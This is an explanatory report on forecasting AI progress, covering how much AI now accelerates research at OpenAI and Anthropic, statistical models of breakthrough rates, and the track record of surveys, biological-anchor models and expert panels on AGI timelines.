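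These calculations hold compute fixed, but better models also bring in revenue that pays for more chips. The added compute could keep research accelerating after a software-only feedback loop would have faded, though more slowly, because data centres take time to build.

### How much of the work AI does now

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimated that in October the company's agents independently completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Results varied greatly by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of the time at writing inference code, the software that runs a trained model.

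Anthropic measures how much of its research and development AI completes with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI's figure of 46% also rose quickly, but the two aren't comparable because OpenAI's is a success rate on tasks of a particular length.

The work that people still have to do limits how much AI can speed up research. If AI does 46% of a project instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the project finishes 1.9 times as fast. If AI does 79%, it finishes 4.8 times as fast, and a tenfold speed-up requires 90%. Running more copies of the same AI can't raise these limits. Tadepalli therefore distinguishes efficiency gains, which provide more AI labour from the same chips, from capability gains, which reduce the share of tasks that only people can do.

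Uneven automation can also speed up progress only temporarily. If AI can improve only the part of the training process that accounts for half its cost, making that part free would only double efficiency. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can at most become twice as fast. AI would have to start improving the remaining parts for the acceleration to continue.

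Cunningham and colleagues calculated how much AI would have to raise research productivity to sustain an acceleration without more staff or compute. In Epoch AI's data, multiplying compute by e, or about 2.7, raises a model's ECI score by about 6.5 points. If better algorithms have the same effect and r is 1, each additional ECI point has to raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

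They compared this threshold with the 16-point rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to Claude Opus 4.8. In a survey for the Claude Mythos Preview release of April 2026, Anthropic's staff had estimated that AI made them four times as productive. Even if that estimate were accurate and AI had given no benefit in early 2025, productivity would have risen by about 9% per point. To meet the threshold, it would have had to rise about tenfold over the 16 points.

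The fourfold estimate is probably too high. In April, Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that AI was as useful to Anthropic as making its employees four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. METR (2026) reviewed the company's use of a staff survey in May and considered it weak evidence, partly because of the sample size and how the questions were framed.

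### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Better evidence came on 5 November 2026, when METR published its assessment of AI's effect on research at Anthropic. Anthropic had invited METR to examine internal data, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR relies on donations and took no payment for the work. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

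METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. Its main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Basis of the estimate | Progress relative to the earlier period | Range |
|---|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times | 1.5–2.8 (95% interval) |
| AECI, other analysis choices | – | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times | – |
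| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times | 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |

In the main analysis, Anthropic made about two years of progress at the old pace in one year. METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though other causes probably helped start it in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

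Outsiders can't check the most important parts of this argument. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers. The redactions include METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration and its analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, so they probably weren't trying to confirm an existing belief.

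Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

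### Whether AI explains the acceleration

If AI alone doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Suppose better methods and growing training compute each supplied half of past progress. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must advance three times as fast to double the overall pace. If labour and experimental compute matter equally in finding those methods, and experimental compute is unchanged, labour must become 3 × 3 = 9 times as productive.

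Cotra's own estimate of the necessary gain is four to nine times at the start of the acceleration. She thinks it may now be about ten times, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put the gain from internal models at about 12 times. If productivity really rose from four times the old level to 12 times while the models improved by no more than about seven ECI points, the gain would meet Cunningham and colleagues' 15% threshold, but both productivity figures are self-reported.

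A tenfold gain is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's 26% figure for August. People would have to spend a tenth as long on each project as before, which means AI would remove most of the human time even from work that staff still supervise closely. That is conceivable, since AI writes more than 80% of the company's approved code, but writing code is only part of research. Either AI assistance improved greatly in the autumn or something else contributed to the acceleration.

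More compute for experiments may explain some of Anthropic's acceleration. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips. If labour and R&D compute rise in the same proportion, Redwood Research's formula attributes 55% of the gain in software progress to labour and 45% to compute. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration. METR's finding covers training compute, which is a separate input from compute for experiments, so it does not settle the question.

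AI might still have caused the extra spending on chips. The distinction matters for a forecast because a speed-up from AI labour can grow as models improve, while one that needs a matching increase in experimental compute will slow when the company can't buy more chips or take them from other uses.

Other sceptics question how large or lasting the acceleration is. Mowshowitz notes that the scores of public models alone could reflect a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise no change in pace, although he thinks the results from internal models rule this out. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of that jump, suggests that an unusually large model may have caused it, in which case later models would fall back towards the earlier trend. It adds that Anthropic may tune its models to its internal benchmarks, which would inflate the company's index.

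The estimate of 1.4 for all developers could mean that the acceleration is smaller than Anthropic's data suggest. Alternatively, according to METR, Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' are. All these measures mainly cover well-specified tasks, so even a true doubling may not extend to work that is hard to check.

There is a fairly strong case that Anthropic's models are improving faster, but the case that AI caused most of the speedup is weaker because it depends on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen. If AI accounted for 40% of the speedup, it would still be an important contributor to its own development, but Anthropic would depend much more on chips than if AI accounted for 80%.

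### Turning the loop into dates

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates the loop to estimate when AI will reach several milestones. In the first of its three stages, AI automates coding. The model extends the trend in METR's time horizons to the task length at which AI should be able to do all of a company's programming, a milestone called Automated Coder. It adjusts the trend for changes in the growth of compute and research labour, and for the help AI gives researchers.

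Next, AI improves at *research taste*, the ability to choose experiments worth running. The simulation uses coding labour and compute to calculate how many experiments a company can run, then uses research taste to estimate how much the company learns from each. Better software makes the AI better at research, and the calculation repeats. Once AI has automated both coding and research taste, progress either accelerates towards superintelligence (AI much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks) or slows as ideas get harder to find.

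A few of the model's 33 parameters have most of the influence on its dates. An important one is the assumed speed-up from AI before coding is fully automated. The December 2025 version put full coding automation about three to five years later than the project's previous model did, in significant part because it assumed a smaller early speed-up. METR's assessment of Anthropic is evidence for a larger speed-up, which would move the dates earlier.

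The required time horizon also matters, and nobody can measure it in advance. Raising it from one working year to ten adds 3.3 doublings, which take about a year if horizons double every 3.6 months and nearly two years if they double every seven. Over time, it matters more whether doublings keep getting shorter. If the next doubling took 3.6 months and each later one took 10% less time than the last, the horizon would exceed any requirement within three years.

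Research taste is even harder to estimate. The model assumes that people far above the median have 3.7 times as much of it, and extends the same relationship to AI. If three standard deviations multiply taste by 3.7, nine multiply it by 3.7^3, or about 50. No person is nine standard deviations above the median, so no one can check whether such a researcher would have ideas 50 times as good.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight parameters and doesn't require full automation of coding or superhuman research taste. Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research and development is late 2032, and most of its simulations produce 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035. This suggests that a model can predict very rapid progress in the 2030s without the more speculative parts of the AI Futures Model. But the date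 depends on compute and algorithms continuing to improve at current rates, so a slowdown in chip supply around 2029 would push it later.

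## What it means to assume a steady stream of breakthroughs

The simplest way to make a long-range forecast is to count past capability leaps and assume that more will arrive at the same average rate. This method leaves out compute, data and research automation. Its assumption is precise enough to test, and AI's record since 1956 fits it poorly.

### Leaps at a constant rate

Statisticians call this model a *Poisson process*. The chance of a leap is the same every year, and leaps are independent, so a leap last year makes one this year neither more nor less likely. If leaps arrive at an average rate of r a year, the chance of exactly k leaps in t years is:

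e^(−rt) × (rt)^k / k!

At an average of one leap every five years, r is 0.2 and the expected total over fifty years is 10 leaps, with a 95% range of about 4 to 17 from chance alone. Any given decade has a 13.5% chance (e^−2) of bringing no leaps, and there is a 52% chance that at least one of the five decades to 2076 brings none. A single decade without a leap would therefore not prove that leaps had stopped.

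### When the rate is unknown

Nobody knows the true rate of breakthroughs. One list of breakthroughs since 2012 has five entries: image recognition, the Transformer, large-scale pretraining, reasoning models, and agents that finish long tasks. Five in 14 years is an average of one every 2.8 years, but five could have happened by chance even if the true rate were much lower.

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, handle this by treating the rate as unknown and updating on what has happened. They start with no preference between high and low rates, whatever the unit of time. After S leaps in T years, their method gives this forecast for the next t years:

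mean = S × t / T

standard deviation = √(mean × (1 + t/T))

Five leaps in 14 years imply about 18 in the next 50, with a standard deviation of 9 and a 95% range of 4 to 39. If we knew the rate was exactly one every 2.8 years, the standard deviation would be only 4.2, so most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing the rate.

Even the forecast of 18 leaps is high. The count begins in 2012 because a leap happened then, so that leap isn't evidence of how often leaps occur. Sevilla and Erdil advise dropping it, which leaves four leaps and a forecast of 14. They then add one imaginary event so that the formula still works when little or nothing has happened, which brings the forecast back to 18. They acknowledge that this addition makes forecasts aggressive.

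The choice of what to count matters more. Jensen, Danks and colleagues (2025), in *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research*, describe three research paradigms before deep neural networks: symbolic processing, knowledge-based systems and statistical machine learning. Depending on whether a forecaster includes these, and when the count begins, the same formula gives very different totals:

| What counts as a leap | Since | Number | Expected in the next fifty years | Standard deviation |
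|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five recent advances | 2012 | 5 | 18 | 9 |
| Reasoning and agents count as one | 2012 | 4 | 14 | 8 |
| As above, without the Transformer | 2012 | 3 | 11 | 7 |
| Five recent advances and three earlier paradigms | 1956 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Five recent advances only | 1956 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| New paradigms only | 1956 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

One could reasonably leave out the Transformer, because it is a network design and most of the new work it made possible came later, with pretraining. A reader interested in what AI can do would probably choose the third row, while one interested in research ideas might choose the last. Their forecasts would differ nearly fourfold, and the formula provides no way to decide which is right.

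### Forecasting AGI from years without it

The same reasoning can produce a forecast for an event that has never happened. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed the *rule of succession*, which says that after S successes in n trials, the chance that the next trial succeeds is (S + 1)/(n + 2). For AGI, a trial could be a year of research, and every year so far counts as a failure.

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) applies the rule to the 64 years after the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which most people regard as the start of AI research. It defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. The rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036. Starting the count in 1800 lowers the chance by 2036 to 7%, and starting it in 2000 raises it to 43%.

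Davidson rejected the 20% because the same rule, applied in 1956 before any trials, gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten years. No sensible person would have expected that of such an ambitious project. The result also depends on the length of a trial. Using monthly instead of yearly trials raises the ten-year figure to 99%. Sevilla and Erdil's version removes this dependence but is still too optimistic wherever there was good reason to expect a long wait.

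Davidson's *semi-informative priors* replace the 50% with a lower first-year chance, which he based on comparable efforts. Among 11 scientific fields that achieved an ambitious goal, the median time to success was 75 years. Notable mathematical conjectures had about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in any given year, though this estimate predates AI's recent success with open problems. He considered these comparisons weak and settled on a first-year chance between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central figure.

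If the first-year chance is 1/N, his usual version puts the chance for the next year at 1/(N + n) after n failures. A first-year chance of 1/300 had therefore fallen to 1/364 by the end of 2020, which gives 4% by 2036. He also tried defining a trial as a percentage increase in total research effort or in the compute behind the largest systems:

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, starting in 2000 |
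|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Growth in researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Growth in compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

These are chances of AGI by 2036. The later rows are higher because Davidson expected research effort and compute to grow quickly, which would produce many trials in a few years. He weighted the three definitions equally, assumed a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100.

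Critics object to the assumption that every trial has the same chance of success. The forum post *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession* argues that improving technology presumably makes success more likely over time. Davidson agrees that the assumption is unrealistic but doubts that it matters much. He compared his framework with models in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and found that their results after a few decades agreed to within a factor of two. A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explainer of the framework, calls the approach useless, arguing that a "first trial" for AGI has no clear meaning.

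A more practical weakness, which Davidson listed himself, is that the framework excludes evidence about how close AGI is. Six years without AGI since 2020 lower its central estimate of the yearly chance from 1/364 to 1/370. Over the same period, METR's time horizon grew from seconds to about a working week. Because its estimate fell slightly despite this progress, the framework is a poor guide to the next decade.

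The calendar-year version, extended from the end of 2026 to 2076, gives a 12% chance of AGI if the first-year chance is 1/300 and 23% if it is 1/100. These figures are best read as a starting point for someone who knows only how many years have passed without success. The framework does show that seventy years of failure are weak evidence against AGI soon, so anyone making a very low forecast needs some other reason to think the problem is extremely hard.

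### The record since 1956

The leaps since 2012 built on one another:

| Advance | Date | New work it made possible | What it relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 2012 | Naming the objects in ordinary photographs | Neural networks from the 1980s, graphics chips, over a million labelled images |
| Transformer | 2017 | Better translation at first | Earlier work on attention |
| Large-scale pretraining | About 2018–2022 | Writing, answering questions and simple programming in one system | The Transformer, web text, far more compute |
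| Reasoning models | 2024 | Long problems in mathematics and code | Pretrained models and reinforcement learning |
| Long-running agents | 2025–2026 | Computer tasks that take people hours or days | Reasoning models and scaffolding |

Almost every breakthrough on the list needed the one before it, so they are not independent. One success raised the chance of the next, which produces clusters with longer gaps between them than a Poisson process would. The range of a fifty-year forecast should therefore extend both higher and lower than the formulas give.

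The timing also counts against a constant rate. The 14 years since 2012 are a fifth of the period since 1956. If five leaps had fallen at random over the whole period, the chance that all of them landed in the last fifth would be 1 in 3,125. If the three earlier paradigms are included, the chance that at least five of the eight landed there is still only about 1%. At a constant rate of five leaps every 14 years, the preceding 56 years would have produced about 20.

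These odds exaggerate the problem somewhat, because anyone can find an unlikely-looking cluster by choosing the dates afterwards. People also remember recent advances more easily than older ones. A researcher in 1990 might have listed several advances from the 1960s and 1980s that now look routine. But a fair list seems very unlikely to have 20 entries.

AI has also had slow periods. In the 1970s, governments cut their support for AI after a critical British review and disappointing results in machine translation. In the late 1980s, the market for *expert systems*, programs built from hand-written rules, collapsed along with the companies that made special computers for them. AAAI (2025), the report of a panel convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, attributes several such "winters" to over-promising.

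Slow decades can occur even if leaps arrive at a constant average rate. At eight leaps in seventy years, nearly a third of decades would have none. The causes of the slow decades are stronger evidence against a constant rate, because a loss of funding lowers the chance of a leap for years at a time. Useful ideas also kept appearing. Researchers popularised *backpropagation*, the method that still trains neural networks, in 1986, just before the second winter, but turning it into the leap of 2012 took 26 years, much faster chips and a huge set of labelled images.

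That delay is a reason to measure the rate of leaps against compute instead of the calendar, as Davidson did in his third definition. Suppose the largest training runs grew fourfold a year from 2012 to 2026. That is 8.4 tenfold steps, or one leap for every 1.7 steps. The generous hardware budget for 2076 allows a further two-billion-fold increase, or 9.3 steps. At the same rate per step, the next fifty years would bring five or six leaps instead of 18.

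Counting leaps by calendar time or by compute implies about one by the end of 2029, while compute is still growing quickly. The two forecasts diverge after that, when compute growth should slow. Counting by research effort would give a different forecast again, because millions of AI researchers could fit decades of trials into a few years, though ideas may also become harder to find. Calendar time is the least plausible of the three as a driver of discovery.

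### Why trends look smooth when ideas arrive in lumps

Many measures of AI rise smoothly, which may seem odd if progress depends on a few leaps. One explanation is that most progress consists of small advances. If independent improvements averaged a hundred a year, their number would vary by only about 10% from year to year, so their total would look like a steady trend. Growing inputs can also produce a steady trend without any new ideas, as the scaling law implies.

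A few large inventions can also produce a smooth curve if their benefits arrive gradually. The Transformer is one of the few changes that account for most of the historical gains in efficiency, and its benefits have grown gradually as training runs have become larger. A smooth trend is therefore weak evidence that large inventions are unimportant.

The recent record combines all three explanations. Reasoning models were a large enough advance to change the slope of most of Epoch AI's trend lines. Yet the capabilities index kept rising while OpenAI's pretraining loss stalled, apparently because reinforcement learning supplied the gains. An index can therefore rise smoothly even when individual sources of progress are uneven, as long as one speeds up when another slows.

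A forecast that extends the trend since 2012 and then adds a new leap every few years counts the same progress twice, because the trend already includes the effects of the five leaps. Such a forecast predicts progress that is too fast. If the leaps stopped, growing compute and existing ideas could sustain the trend for a while, so the slowdown might not be visible until several years later.

### Whether today's methods need a successor

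Over fifty years, the most consequential leap might be one that replaces deep neural networks or changes them beyond recognition. Jensen and colleagues argue that every paradigm looks final while it is dominant. Its early supporters stress what it can do, its limits become clear later, and researchers are too busy exploiting it to look for the next one. They describe six possible successors, which they present as possible and not necessarily likely:

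- *Neuro-symbolic AI* combines neural networks with explicit logic.
- *Neuromorphic AI* runs on hardware that imitates nerve cells and uses little power.
- *Embodied AI* learns by acting in the physical world.
- *Multi-agent AI* divides work among specialised agents.
- *Human-centred AI* has social understanding built in from the start.
- *Quantum AI* relies on quantum computing.

Many researchers agree that something is missing. In a survey for the AAAI report, 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. More than 60% thought a system with human-like reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic. IBM's *Beyond big models* lists Francesca Rossi, who led the AAAI panel, among the doubters, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis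 of Google DeepMind among the leaders who expect scaling to bring AGI within reach.

The 76% figure deserves less weight than it usually gets. Two-thirds of the 475 participants worked in universities, where few people can train the largest models or study their internals. Participants also chose which topics to answer questions about, and only 31% answered those on embodied AI, so the AGI figure may come from a similarly self-selected group. The panel finished its work in spring 2025, when reasoning models were new and agents could handle tasks of an hour or two.

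Its specific criticisms are more useful, because later results bear on several of them:

| Weakness identified in 2025 | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Long-term planning | Time horizon up from about two hours to about a working week on software tasks |
| Continual learning and memory | Clear gains from notes over tens of hours of practice, with nothing comparable shown over months |
| Causal reasoning | Near-perfect scores in small games whose rules the agent must discover by acting |
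| Interaction with the physical world | Some progress on robotics evaluations, but no general measure |

The claim about planning has held up worst. Jensen and colleagues likewise wrote in July 2025 that language models were less effective at multi-step reasoning, and models have since solved open problems in mathematics. The claim about memory and Richard Sutton's case for continual learning are both still unresolved. The results from games are encouraging on causal reasoning, but a small game with fixed rules is very different from a hospital ward. The sceptics' position on physical work remains largely untested.

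The evidence for Altman's view is also mixed. Jensen and colleagues quote him as writing in 2025 that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, which brings "continuous and predictable gains". The gains have continued, but they have been less predictable than he suggested, since OpenAI's own pretraining loss stalled and later fell sharply. Under a logarithmic law, steady exponential growth in resources would also produce steady progress, but progress sped up in 2024 on three of Epoch AI's four measures. Heavier use of inference compute, which his formula includes, might explain some of that acceleration.

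Part of the disagreement is about what "current approaches" means. The agents of 2026 are still Transformers that developers pretrain on text, but they also depend on large-scale reinforcement learning, external notes and programs that check their work. When a model writes a proof and a conventional program verifies every step, supporters of neuro-symbolic AI and supporters of scaling could both fairly claim the result. Multi-agent AI is also in use, as with the critic agent in the Remote Labor Index tests, but it runs on the kind of model it was supposed to replace.

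A successor to today's AI paradigm may well appear by 2076, whether or not AGI needs one. Four paradigms in seventy years imply an 80% to 88% chance of at least one more in the next fifty, depending on whether the calculation includes Sevilla and Erdil's imaginary event. If today's methods reach AGI first, AI systems could discover the successor themselves. If today's methods level off before AGI, the date of AGI depends on when the successor arrives, and four past examples are far too few to tell whether that will be in 2035 or 2065.

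## What surveys, panels and models have forecast, and how they fared

AI has had too few breakthroughs for forecasters to predict the next one from the timing of past ones, so most published forecasts rely on expert judgement or on a model of what drives progress. People have made such forecasts since 1950, and the periods covered by a few of the oldest have ended.

### Forecasts old enough to check

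In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing described an imitation game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. He expected that in about fifty years a computer with 10^9 bits of storage would play so well that an average interrogator would identify it correctly no more than 70% of the time after five minutes of questioning.

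Home computers had that much storage, 125 megabytes, by the late 1990s, but no program in 2000 came close to playing the game as well as Turing had predicted. In 2025, about 75 years after he made his fifty-year forecast, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran five-minute games in which interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Turing judged the growth of hardware well but underestimated how much the task would need, since GPT-4.5 almost certainly takes up thousands of times more storage than he allowed.

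Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, was much less accurate. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work a man can do". In 1985 the best commercial AI was expert systems, which worked only in narrow fields. Machines still can't do most physical jobs, 41 years after Simon's deadline. He and Allen Newell had also predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39.

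In 1973 the British AI researcher Donald Michie published a survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. He asked them when a computer would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. Hardly anyone expected it within ten years, and most answers were split fairly evenly among 20 years, 50 years and more than 50. The median forecast was about 2022. That was too early, but perhaps by only a few years if Mollick is right that the best models of late 2026 are "almost" AGI. Respondents chose from a handful of round numbers, so luck may explain much of how close they came.

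### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences four times, asking nearly the same questions each time. For three of those surveys, the table gives the year by which the combined forecast reached a 50% chance.

| Round | Respondents | Machines better and cheaper at every task | Machines better and cheaper at every occupation |
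|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The fourth round, conducted in December 2024 and published in 2026, drew more than 1,000 researchers, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The researchers' median date for AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics was about 2054.

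The forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the 15 months that included the launch of ChatGPT. Researchers' long-range forecasts evidently depend heavily on recent events.

Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents for the chance of success by given years, and the other half for the years at which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The first group's forecast reached 50% after 34 years and the second group's after 17. The researchers assigned people to the two groups at random, so the difference came from the wording.

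The 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations must be largely an effect of how the questions were framed, since machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The survey randomly assigned 1,714 people to the question about tasks and 774 to the one about occupations, so the two groups are unlikely to have held very different beliefs.

The two sets of questions also differed in other ways. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations first estimated when four jobs would be automated, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Having just thought about a job that is so hard to automate, they may well have given a later date for all occupations. The gap exceeded sixty years in all three rounds, so it was not due to chance in one sample.

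As a third method, Grace and colleagues asked researchers what share of the progress needed for human-level performance in their own area had happened since they started working in it, then extrapolated from that rate. The median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 years from the question about every task and 93 from the question about every occupation.

Combining the answers adds another uncertainty. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement. If one researcher is certain that a milestone will arrive in 2040 and another is certain of 2140, the average curve reaches 50% in 2040 and stays there for a century. A slight change in either person's confidence could then move the combined date by decades. The occupation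 forecasts are especially sensitive to this because they have long tails.

The survey is still good evidence of what researchers believe, though their beliefs don't establish when AGI will arrive. About 15% of the researchers invited in 2023 took part. Katja Grace explains in *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology* that the invitation was vague about the topic to keep people with strong views from dominating the responses. She calls the forecasts rough estimates and sees little reason to think them highly reliable.

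### Compute anchored to the brain

Another approach uses the human brain to estimate how much computation a human-level system would need, and predicts that AGI will arrive when developers can afford that much. The AI Futures Project credits Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg with pioneering the method. The most detailed version is Ajeya Cotra's draft report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020).

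Cotra forecast *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She started from the compute needed to train such a system with 2020 methods, and used several "anchors", each a guess at that amount based on a different comparison with biology. Davidson's semi-informative priors instead use the record of past failures.

The lowest anchor is the computation a human brain performs over a billion seconds of life, or 32 years. This is about 10^24 operations if the brain performs about 10^15 a second. The highest anchor treats the whole of evolution as the training run and comes to about 10^41 operations. For the anchors in between, Cotra estimated the computation needed to train a neural network that uses about as much computation as a brain when it runs, on tasks whose feedback takes anywhere from seconds to years to arrive. She weighted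 the anchors by plausibility and gave most of the weight to the middle ones.

She then projected the price of computing, the gains from better methods and the money developers would spend, to estimate when they could afford each amount of computing. The median date was about 2050. In August 2022 she moved her own median to about 2040, with a 35% chance by 2036. One reason was that AI able to automate AI research might be transformative enough, and could be easier to build than a system good at everything. Another was that deep learning had continued to improve with scale.

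The anchors differ by a factor of 10^17, so Cotra's choice of weights largely determines the date. Grok 4's training compute is already 500 times the lowest anchor, but the highest anchor is 200 trillion times Grok 4's compute. Turing allowed too little hardware. At the other extreme, a forecaster who relied on the evolutionary anchor alone would expect no transformative AI this century without enormous gains in efficiency.

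Her assumption about better methods can be checked sooner. She expected the compute needed for a fixed result to halve every two to three years, a four- to eightfold gain over six years. Tadepalli's average estimate of 2.5 times a year implies a gain of about 240-fold from 2020 to 2026. Some of that measured gain depends on growing compute, but even a rate of 1.9 times a year would give a 47-fold gain. Her model assumed that methods would improve too slowly, and correcting this would bring its forecast date forward whichever anchor is right.

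### What the LEAP panel expects

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) introduced LEAP, a panel in which 339 experts from industry, academia and policy answer new questions every month. Members of the public also take part, as do *superforecasters*, people with excellent records on earlier forecasting questions. LEAP's eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, included the AGI question whose definition covers non-physical work at up to five times the cost of human labour.

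The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The dates that experts gave assume that this happens. Multiplying them by 80% gives a rough overall forecast:

| By | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts on its panel gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century, with a median date of 2050 if it does. Without that condition, the experts' forecast doesn't reach a 50% chance until the late 2050s. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047 if AGI arrives this century.

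The overall figures are approximate because the median of a set of products is generally different from the product of the medians. Imagine three panellists:

| | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Median year if it arrives | Chance by 2050 if it arrives | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 2035 | 80% | 76% |
| Second | 80% | 2060 | 35% | 28% |
| Third | 40% | 2050 | 50% | 20% |

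The panellists' median probability of AGI is 80%, and their median date for it, if it arrives, is 2050. Combining these medians would give a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, but the median of the panellists' overall forecasts is 28%. An accurate figure requires multiplying each person's answers before taking the median. The error from combining medians could be considerable if people who think AGI is likely also expect it early, as seems natural.

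Panellists have slowly raised their forecasts of AI's impact. In mid-2025 and again in wave 8, the institute asked them to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among people who answered both times, experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

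### The AI Futures Project's dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), from the AI Futures Project, gives a much earlier forecast. It is a month-by-month scenario in which AI automates AI research and reaches superintelligence. The year in the title was the group's single most likely date at publication, and their medians were somewhat later.

The project forecasts three milestones. An *Automated Coder* exists when the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A *superhuman AI researcher* exists when a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on the world's best human team working without AI. *Top-expert-dominating AI* is better than top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. All the recent dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

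For the Automated Coder, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave these dates in August:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The medians are 26 months apart, but the 90% dates are forty years apart. Lifland gave a 10% chance that coding would not be automated until 2070 or later, even without a deliberate slowdown. Forecasters who share a model and agree about the next few years can still disagree widely about the decades after.

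Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, and to November 2027 by August. In December 2025, the project had revised its model in the opposite direction, making its dates several years later.

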